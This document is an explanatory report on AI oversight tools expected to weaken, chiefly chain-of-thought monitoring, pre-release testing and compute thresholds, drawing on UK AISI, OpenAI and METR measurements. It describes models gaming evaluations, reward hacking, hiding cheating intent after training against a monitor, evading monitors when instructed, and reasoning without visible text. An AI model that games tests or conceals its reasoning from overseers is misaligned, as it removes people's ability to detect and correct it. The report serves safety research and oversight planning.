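# Planning around AI oversight tools that are expected to stop working

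## Why some oversight tools are temporary

An AI oversight tool, sometimes called a "safety affordance", is any means by which people detect, test for or limit dangerous behaviour in an AI system. Examples include software that monitors what a model writes while it works, tests that a company runs before release, and laws that require developers to report very large training runs. Several of these tools work only because of properties of current AI systems or current markets for computer chips. An oversight tool is temporary if researchers expect the property it depends on to weaken.

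A company that builds AI systems, or a government that regulates them, must then decide how much to rely on the tool and whether to extend its life or replace it. The tool works now but will probably work less well later, though nobody can say when. Relying on it heavily may leave the company with nothing to use when it fails. Trying to extend its life takes engineers away from other work and may achieve nothing if the decline was coming anyway, while a substitute may perform worse than the original for years. Waiting is also risky. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, says that progress in capability has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science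 and Trade Committee, reaches a similar conclusion about managing AI risks in general.

Readable reasoning is the best-studied case. Today's leading models write out step-by-step text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of an intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), signed by people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and elsewhere, called this a unique opportunity for safety and warned that it may be fragile.

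Testing and review at human speed is a second, older tool. People can still test a model before release and read its output in time for the results to affect what happens next. This depends on AI producing no more work than people can check, and on models behaving in tests roughly as they do in use.

Oversight based on computing power may also be temporary. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips, in such large data centres, that a government can find out who is doing it. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has duties such as reporting to a regulator. This kind of oversight becomes less effective if developers can reach the same capabilities with much less computation, or with computation that is harder to detect.

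UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability depends on the overseen system as much as on the monitor, so the same monitor can do well on one model and badly on its successor. The monitor is often a language model that reads another model's actions, its reasoning or both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the aim of monitoring as stopping an agent before it causes harm.

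A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers have begun to base safety cases on temporary tools. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says developers would need to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single passes of computation alone, without written reasoning, and that the reasoning it does write remains monitorable. Both claims are about a particular model, so the same argument can be sound for one model and fail for the next.

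Human review can also become less effective over time. Google DeepMind made a safety case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its developers' wishes. The case partly assumed that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that DeepMind asserted this without demonstrating it, and that the level of oversight will not stay constant, because review capacity is unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output and people look less closely at systems they have come to trust.

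### The *Loss of Oversight* study

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published by UK AISI in May 2026, surveys how oversight might degrade. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from frontier AI developers, government, NGOs and academia. For each source of evidence about a model, it examines which properties of current systems make that source useful, how those properties could erode, and what technical steps might preserve them.

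The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four "oversight surfaces", the parts of a system where an overseer can look:

- internal activations, the numerical states inside the model as it computes
- the chain of thought
- external actions, such as running code or sending a message
- communication between AI agents

The study identifies more than twenty "degradation pathways" across the field, which are ways an oversight method could lose its value. Some are already visible. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation gaming, and this threatens the validity of some audits. Other pathways are hypothetical. Future systems might store their memories as vectors of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their own weights between deployments.

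Taylor and colleagues rated the pathways for likelihood and severity. Likelihood follows the PHIA probability yardstick, a standard British government scale on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. Severity has four levels, from low to extremely high, and measures how badly a pathway would damage its channel of oversight if it arose. The ratings cover the period before AI systems fully automate AI research and development, so estimating when a "likely" pathway might arise requires a separate forecast of when that automation will come. The top severity level is for pathways that would substantially compromise a channel "with no clear fallback", so severity depends partly on how ready the substitutes are, which effort can change.

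The study's central conclusion is that current oversight depends on properties that today's AI systems happen to have. UK AISI's examples are reasoning in text, a limited ability to game evaluations, and internal representations that people can interpret. Taylor and colleagues think many of these are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. They are more confident in the overall direction than in any single pathway. Several pathways that are each unlikely can together make some failure likely. If ten independent pathways each had a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurred would be about 89 per cent. Real pathways are not independent, since growth in general capability drives several of them at once. Dependence makes it less certain that something will fail, but more likely that several tools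 will fail together, which is a problem for developers who plan to combine many imperfect safeguards. In a personal post about the study, Taylor, the lead author, recommends that safety researchers investigate which monitoring methods are likely to degrade for the same reasons.

UK AISI judges that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor calls the situation "Not great, not terrible" because overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but oversight may be easier now than it will be later.

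How much weight can a study like this carry? It is a structured collection of judgements, and 25 interviews will not settle a forecast. The recommendations are the authors' own, and not every interviewee endorses them. The experts also disagreed on points that bear directly on what to do:

- Some expect latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal numerical states without writing text, to replace today's readable reasoning. Others doubt it.
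- They differ over whether it is enough to watch what a model does and to block, undo or rerun suspicious actions, or whether developers need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned.
- They differ over "honeypots", staged situations meant to tempt a misaligned model into showing itself, and so over how much current alignment tests prove.
- They differ over whether a model that learns honesty or transparency in training will keep to it in real use.
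- They differ over how far models will come to think in concepts that people do not share, and how much it would matter.

The disagreement about latent reasoning is tied to the one about monitoring actions, because the importance of readable reasoning depends on whether monitoring actions is enough to prevent harm. If it is enough, losing readable reasoning is a setback, but if it is not, overseers lose one of their strongest sources of evidence. The available measurements suggest the worse case. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. Taylor and colleagues likewise treat action monitoring as a minimum safeguard, useful mostly where a harmful action is plainly incriminating.

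Since May the institute has been able to check its forecast against measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the relevant properties through UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of the properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. For example, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The same institute made both the forecast and the measurements, but for at least some of the properties the claim now rests on an observed trend rather than expert opinion.

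### Three causes of decline

The pathways differ in what sets them going, and it helps to separate decline through capability growth, decline through use and decline through choice.

Some oversight tools become less effective as models grow more capable, without anyone intending it. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one example. On hard enough problems, a model has to write its reasoning down because the text is a necessary part of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes this from earlier research as the reason monitoring works at all. A more capable model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. OpenAI found that its models with lower perplexity, meaning they were better at predicting text after basic training, also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Developers can hardly avoid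 this effect while building stronger models, because basic training aims at better prediction. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so having a larger model write at length may recover some of the lost monitorability.

Training can also make an oversight tool unreliable. Suppose a monitor reads a model's reasoning and flags an intention to cheat on a task. The developer could investigate, or could use the flag in training, so that the model loses reward whenever the monitor objects. This training rewards a model that stops intending to cheat, but it equally rewards one that still cheats and no longer writes about it, so the developer can then learn very little from the absence of a flag. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that training on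 the chain of thought may degrade its monitorability, but does not conclude that developers should never do it. Process supervision, which grades a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers, may improve safety directly, and the Forum allows that future research could show this to be worth the loss of monitorability. Training can make tests unreliable too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to game the benchmark.

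Some oversight tools decline because a developer chooses a design or working practice that removes the property the tool depends on. The clearest example is a move to latent reasoning, which might improve performance but would mean losing readable text. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would let outsiders follow architectural changes by having companies work with third parties on verified reports of "opaque serial depth", roughly how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without a readable step. Human review can also weaken through choice, even without a new architecture. The external review of DeepMind's safety case notes that companies may give agents broader autonomy, or loosen the rules on when an agent must ask permission, for the sake of speed.

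Some oversight tools decline for reasons that fall somewhere between capability growth and choice. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can raise chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains or leaves out. Developers who train a model by reward aren't using up a monitor or choosing to hide anything. But they do choose their training methods, and could choose others if they were willing to accept a monitorability tax, the performance, money or time they give up to keep a model monitorable.

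The cause of a tool's decline determines who can do anything about it. When capability growth is responsible, care by one company changes little, and money spent on maintaining the tool may keep it working for only a few more months. Whoever holds a tool largely controls how fast it declines through use. A company that keeps its monitor out of training can expect its readings to stay informative for longer, whatever its competitors do. When a tool declines because developers choose to abandon it, the technical problem is small and the difficulty lies in incentives. A company can keep its readable architecture for as long as it likes, but if a rival gains from dropping one, the pressure to follow will grow.

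If a developer's own training makes an oversight tool less effective but the developer blames progress, it will give up a tool it could have kept. A developer that instead blames its training methods for a decline caused by scale will accept the monitorability tax for little benefit. The cause is even harder for outsiders to identify. When a model reasons well without text, they cannot tell whether scale or a new design is responsible unless the developer discloses it.

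### Four responses

A company or government that has a temporary tool can use it more, make it last longer, replace it, or slow the development that is making it less effective.

One option is to use a temporary tool as much as possible while it works. Taylor and colleagues think existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures if developers had applied them, which suggests that today's tools could be used more. They also rank readable reasoning among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act, but it can serve that purpose only while the reasoning stays readable.

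Developers can keep an oversight tool working longer by protecting the property it depends on. *Loss of Oversight* recommends holding the most informative and fragile surfaces out of training, keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keeping logs good enough to reconstruct an incident. It also asks developers to forecast whether the properties behind their safety claims will last. Protecting a tool can conflict with using it, since a developer who holds the chain of thought out of training gives up any safety gains that training on it might have brought.

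Replacing an oversight tool means building the next one before the current one fails. Candidates include white-box methods, which examine a model's internal representations, and training that makes models more forthcoming about their own conduct. Simple white-box techniques are already entering production use, but the advanced ones are not ready for broad safety-critical work. One reason to begin while the old tools still work comes from EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which argues that people depend on AI assistance to keep oversight up to date, and can rely on it only as long as they can catch and correct uncooperative tendencies in the systems providing it. If oversight falls too far behind, they lose the help they needed to catch up.

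Slowing development is not among the study's main recommendations, but Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026. Cotra adds that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want a slower pace of development overall. Slowing directly delays the decline of oversight tools that weaken as models become more capable, the problem the other responses address least well. It does not protect a monitor that a developer is training against.

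## Judging how long readable reasoning will last

A chain of thought is informative partly because of how the network is built and partly because of habits the model learned from human writing. These two reasons may stop holding at different times, so an estimate of how long the tool will last has to start from how it works.

### Why written reasoning reveals anything

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information about the text so far up through the stack, and each layer does a bounded amount of work. A layer can do many small calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before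 it writes the next token.

A model with 100 layers cannot finish a 500-step problem in one pass if each step needs the answer to the one before. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so even if every layer completes a full step, the model gets through only 100. It can, however, write an intermediate result as text, which enters at the bottom layer when the model computes the next token. Writing n tokens raises the longest possible chain of dependent steps from about 100 to about 100 × n. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore describes the text as a form of working memory, and cites theoretical work showing that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve problems that it cannot solve without one.

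This argument does not guarantee that people can read the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Current models mostly do not, because they learned language from human writing and tend to keep using it as people do. The paper's "externalised reasoning property" combines the two points: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes.

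The usual training method also helps keep reasoning readable. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers and don't score the reasoning. If a model's answers admit to cheating, training will remove the admission from the answers, but it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, where the intention to cheat can stay visible. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls monitoring the reasoning the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave outside their training. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly so that no one would have a motive to tidy it up.

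*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published in July 2025, separates two reasons why a model might reason aloud. One is necessity, meaning the model cannot do the task without writing. The other is propensity, meaning it could do the task without writing but tends to write its thoughts down anyway. Necessity guarantees that a monitor will have reasoning to read, at least on hard tasks, whereas a change in training could remove a propensity without making the model any more capable.

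Models caught exploiting flaws in their reward, or obeying instructions planted in a web page, have often said so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how often this happened because the model needed to write out its reasoning to do the task, rather than because it tended to do so anyway. They think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems unnoticed, because such acts take planning, but they leave open whether all do. An agent that already controls a payment system doesn't need a long plan to misdirect a payment, and companies are giving agents more authority of that sort.

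### How the text could stop being informative

Reasoning could become less readable if its language drifts. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the reasoning to stay in good English, so a model may adopt abbreviations or odd usages that work just as well. Earlier experiments with smaller language models produced this kind of drift. Models start from human language, which slows the drift, but heavier training by reward allows more of it.

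Training pressure on the text is a more immediate danger, and the main evidence for it is a March 2025 experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Their agents wrote code, and a second model read the agents' reasoning for signs that they intended to cheat. This monitor detected cheating far better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than o3-mini, could monitor o3-mini effectively.

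The team then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that an agent lost reward for writing down a plan to cheat. A little of this pressure improved behaviour, but with too much, the agents still cheated at a significant rate and their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Because it is hard to tell when reasoning has become misleading in this way, Baker and colleagues suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, even where grading it would improve behaviour in the short run.

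The amount of training pressure on a model's reasoning matters. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, and after investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agreed, and its author judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry that the news had raised about deploying those models. A small amount of accidental grading therefore need not ruin readable reasoning as an oversight tool, but this case offers little reassurance about larger amounts or longer exposure.

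Training can also shape a model's written reasoning when developers don't grade it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training that makes the answers look agreeable may make the reasoning look agreeable too. Also, if a company uses a monitor to find and close loopholes in its training tasks, the ones that remain are those that models exploited without writing about it. Over many training runs, this selects for models that don't mention the loopholes they exploit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists both effects, and a rule against grading the chain of thought would not prevent either.

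Drift and training pressure make a model's written reasoning harder to read or less revealing, but the model still has to write if it can't think through the task otherwise. Growth in no-CoT capability (how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning) removes that need.

Designing a model to use latent reasoning has the same effect. A developer can let the model pass numerical states back into itself instead of words, which opens the route from upper layers to lower ones that the standard transformer lacks. A milder version is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which the model runs the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. In the 100-layer example, running all the layers twice would allow about 200 dependent steps per token, so the model would still need text to solve the 500-step problem. Running them a hundred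 times would allow about 10,000 steps, enough to solve it without text.

### Measuring how much a monitor can tell

Researchers need a metric to track a decline. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, provided one that the company still uses. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate (how often the monitor detects the property it was asked about when that property is present) multiplied by the true negative rate (how often it reports that the property is absent when it is).

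Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0 because it clears none of the honest runs, and one that never flags anything also scores 0. Flagging at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for this score because, if only 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, a useless monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate.

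A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, then over a million runs the monitor that scored 0.72 would catch 800 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 99,900 others. Whether that is tolerable depends on what follows a flag, because paging an engineer is much more disruptive than automatically rerunning a suspicious step.

The test suite contains three kinds of test. In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In process tests, they give the model a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, they check whether the monitor can tell if the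 model's output has some measurable property, such as containing code that exploits a flaw in the grading. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data and the scoring code in April (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so outsiders can run the tests on any model whose reasoning they can see.

The first results were encouraging. Besides finding that monitoring reasoning works better than monitoring actions alone, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale the company was then using. It also reported that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. A company can therefore improve monitorability by choosing the smaller model and can estimate the "monitorability tax", which is the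 extra computation needed for the same work.

### Whether the text was ever a faithful record

Some researchers doubt that the chain of thought ever reliably showed how models reach their answers. In experiments since 2023, models given a hint often used it, then wrote reasoning that reached the answer on other grounds. Studies of models' internals have also found computation that never appears in the text. On this view, the chain of thought is closer to a justification than a transcript, so developers should not regret losing it.

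*Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that a model's written reasoning is incomplete, and *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes overseers don't need to establish that it is faithful. An overseer has specific questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, and can answer many of them from an incomplete record. Investigators likewise learn a great deal from a company's emails, even though the emails don't record everything its managers think.

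The reply to the sceptics works better for some uses than for others. If a model's reasoning sets out a plan to sabotage a task, that is strong evidence, however much else the model left unwritten. Clean reasoning is weaker evidence, and it weakens further as the monitor's catch rate falls. Suppose that one run in 100 involves misbehaviour and that the monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest runs. If it catches 80 per cent of bad runs, a clean reading lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent, a clean reading lowers the chance to about 0.8 per cent, which is hardly useful. Incident investigators mostly need evidence of misbehaviour, while safety cases depend on clean readings. The sceptics' objection is therefore most damaging to safety cases, which will also be the first to suffer from any decline.

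### What the 2026 measurements found

Measuring whether a model would deliberately hide its reasoning is difficult, because present models may have no reason to try. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, published in March 2026, instead measured how often models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lower case, while solving ordinary problems. On a test set of over 13,000 tasks, OpenAI reported compliance rates from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent across 13 reasoning models. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it. Compliance was lower when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

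Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reported a much higher rate for Astra than for two earlier models on the same kind of test. Short reasoning is easier to control than long reasoning, so the company compared chains of thought of similar length. In those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase held across all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. UK AISI ran its own version and got 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol. The percentages differ a good deal between the two sets of tests, so none is a fixed property of a model, but Astra followed the instruction more often than Sol in both.

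Models still have less control over their reasoning when it is long. 凤凰网科技 reported that, in the institute's December study, recent models had difficulty leaving out forbidden content when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The study's finding applies only to models under explicit instruction, and it gave no figure for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

The rise in no-CoT capability may matter more, because it bears on whether models need to write out their reasoning at all. UK AISI measures this capability with competition mathematics. Its testers make the model answer immediately and find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, expressed as the time a strong student would need. In September, Astra scored 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6, a ratio of more than eight. In December, they scored about 40 minutes and six minutes, a ratio nearly as large.

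According to the OpenAI system card, the institute warned that contamination may have inflated its September estimate. If the problems or similar ones were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled some answers instead of working them out. That would make the jump smaller but probably not remove it, since OpenAI's own tests found that the range of tasks Astra can do without reasoning had greatly expanded. Competition mathematics is also an odd way to measure the ability to carry out sabotage, since nobody has shown that 40 minutes of a student's algebra corresponds to 40 minutes of planning how to mislead a colleague.

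Astra also scored lower than Sol on the monitorability metric itself. In tests where nobody prompted the model to hide anything, monitors reading only its reasoning did worse than they had with Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI traced most of the gap to shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed. More of Astra's chains were also empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, its monitorability mostly recovered. This pattern is consistent with a model that depends less on written reasoning and also tends to produce less of it.

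Scores did not recover on two tests, one covering destructive actions and the other health questions that come with a patient's opinion. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that information. The sceptics have a point here, because longer reasoning does not help a monitor much if it omits the real influence. However, monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them.

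UK AISI also found some drift in the language. Astra's reasoning is more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's and contains more phrases with no clear meaning, though a reader can generally follow it. The institute had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, when an overseer of agents would most want to read it.

When testers instruct models to evade monitors in simulated settings, recent models succeed more often than earlier ones did. So far, however, models still need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and when a side problem was hard enough to require written working, a monitor with the full record always noticed it. This supports the company's view that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, but doesn't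 quite establish it, because a model can also write down the innocent parts of a plan, such as a timetable or a list of files, and leave only the incriminating step unwritten. How far monitoring can be relied on then depends on how hard that one step is, regardless of how long the rest of the plan is.

In November OpenAI followed up with a study of what causes the two warning signs, no-CoT capability and controllability. The section on causes of decline covers its findings on better pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. It calls the two signs imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

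### Why the March and November studies seem to disagree

In March, more post-training was associated with less control over the reasoning, but the November finding was that reinforcement learning could increase that control. Both findings may be correct for the models they describe. The OpenAI system card reports that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which the company had not seen in previous models. Something about the newer models, or about how OpenAI trains them, seems to have reversed the effect.

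Length may be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning has usually taught models to reason at greater length, and long reasoning is hard to control. A model could therefore get worse at the March test just by learning to write more, even if its control over any given paragraph had not changed. Astra tends to write less than its predecessor, which may have helped it on the test. But length cannot be the full explanation, because Astra also beats earlier models at matched lengths.

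The December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did no meaningful harm was about monitorability, not controllability. A model can get better at following instructions about its reasoning without using that ability, so controllability may change well before monitorability does. But a developer who used the finding to justify more reinforcement learning in 2026 would have been relying on evidence about older models. With each new generation of models, developers need to test again whether a training method is harmless.

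### The dispute over what caused Astra's decline

OpenAI leans towards general capability as the explanation for the rise in controllability. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that architectural changes do not account for the rise. It also found that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability. Under this explanation, a smarter model is better at managing its own reasoning and has less need to write it down.

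Pachocki gives a somewhat broader list of reasons why "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Better pretraining makes models much smarter without any written reasoning, and models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning process. Another reason has more to do with how models are trained and used than with how intelligent they are. Models now mix reasoning with talking to people, using tools and exchanging messages with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between text they grade and text they leave alone.

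Others suspected the architecture. Press reports in early September said Astra uses recurrent depth, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-signed the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Pachocki responded publicly that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline does not depend on architecture. If that is right, Astra does far less hidden computation than people assumed when they first reacted with alarm.

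Architecture may still have played a limited role. The system card's denial concerns controllability, but extra depth would probably show up first in no-CoT capability, which the November study found some architectural changes improve. It is unclear whether a change within a factor of two could explain much of an eightfold jump, and outsiders cannot settle the question without training data and architectural details that only OpenAI has.

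The main evidence for a training cause is how abrupt the change was. Controllability went from 1.7 to 16.1 to 60.9 per cent over three models, and its response to reinforcement learning changed direction. Smooth growth in capability could produce this pattern if models suddenly gain control over their reasoning once they are capable enough. So could a change in training, such as the use of more text written by other models, which the November study links to higher controllability. The two warning signs are correlated, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since a change in training might have raised both. General capability probably explains much of the decline, but the evidence that it explains all of it is weak.

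### What each explanation implies for the tool's lifetime

If capability is the main cause, the tool won't last long and developers can do little to extend its life, because each stronger model needs written reasoning for fewer kinds of misbehaviour. Another jump the size of Astra's would take the no-CoT figure from about 40 minutes to between four and six hours. The exact number is too uncertain to plan around, since it is extrapolated from very few models and the test at one end may be contaminated. But OpenAI expects that if future generations decline in a similar way, it would soon be significantly less confident that its current monitoring systems can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour.

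If reasoning is readable because of the model's architecture, how long it stays readable would depend on companies' design decisions. Keeping a model's depth low preserves most of its need to reason in text, but scaling up recurrence could remove that need in a single release. Past trends would then give little warning, because the measurements would look fine until that release.

If training caused the loss, some of it may be recoverable. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in controllability in future runs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe one approach, an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Because the method uses no monitor, the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression,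 one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

The result is promising, but there are two reasons for caution. Reasoning can predict an output well without revealing the motive behind it, which overseers often want to know. The method also seems better suited to restoring a model's habit of writing out its reasoning than its need to do so. A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning will still be able to after the extra training, and might stop writing if something later gave it a reason to. Pachocki, who thinks the difficulties may be surmountable, hopes to combine reading the reasoning with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, which would make the text one source of evidence among several.

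Since all three causes may be at work, a single expiry date would be misleading. Readable reasoning is failing first for short tasks. To catch simple misbehaviour in the newest models, monitors already depend on the models writing out their reasoning from habit, and that habit is weaker than it was a year ago. Present models still have to write out plans that would take a person days, and 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI considers monitoring useful even though it sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. A developer could reasonably expect the reasoning text to support incident investigations for at least another generation of models, but it would be rash to expect a safety case to last that long if it treats clean reasoning as proof of good conduct.

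## Judging how long testing and review at human speed will keep up

Pre-release testing and human review could fail in several ways. Tasks may become so long that nobody can afford to hire people to do them for comparison. AI systems may produce more work than reviewers can read. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and extra time and staff would do little to fix that.

### Tasks too long for people to time

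A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually to human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the nonprofit evaluator METR, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in expert working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Evaluators call this step baselining. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

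P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model should complete a four-hour task 80 per cent of the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The contractors know less about the task than an employee would, so METR thinks its figures overestimate how long a professional would need in an ordinary job.

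Fitting the curve requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, so the estimate becomes imprecise when the hard tasks run out. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI described this happening with Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

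Writing longer tasks is only part of the remedy, because someone also has to measure how long people take to do them. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a new suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's new suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, and for the longest tasks METR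 has already had to rely on informed guesses about how long a person would need.

For example, if a model's horizon is 20 hours and doubles every four months, a single task at the horizon will fill a 170-hour working month after 4 × log2(170/20), or about 12 months. With the November figures, a horizon of one working week (taken as 40 hours) and a doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes 3.6 × log2(170/40), or about seven and a half months.

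Suppose METR then wanted three successful human attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks. That would take 15,300 hours, or seven and a half years of one person's work. A well-funded evaluator could hire enough people to make the attempts in parallel, but each attempt would still take a month, and the horizon would grow by about a fifth in that time. If the trend held for a little over 14 months from the November figures, a task at the horizon would take a person 3.6 months, and the horizon would double in the time it took someone to finish the task.

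The trend is better established than the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error moves the date by more than four months, so the seven and a half months above could be about three to twelve.

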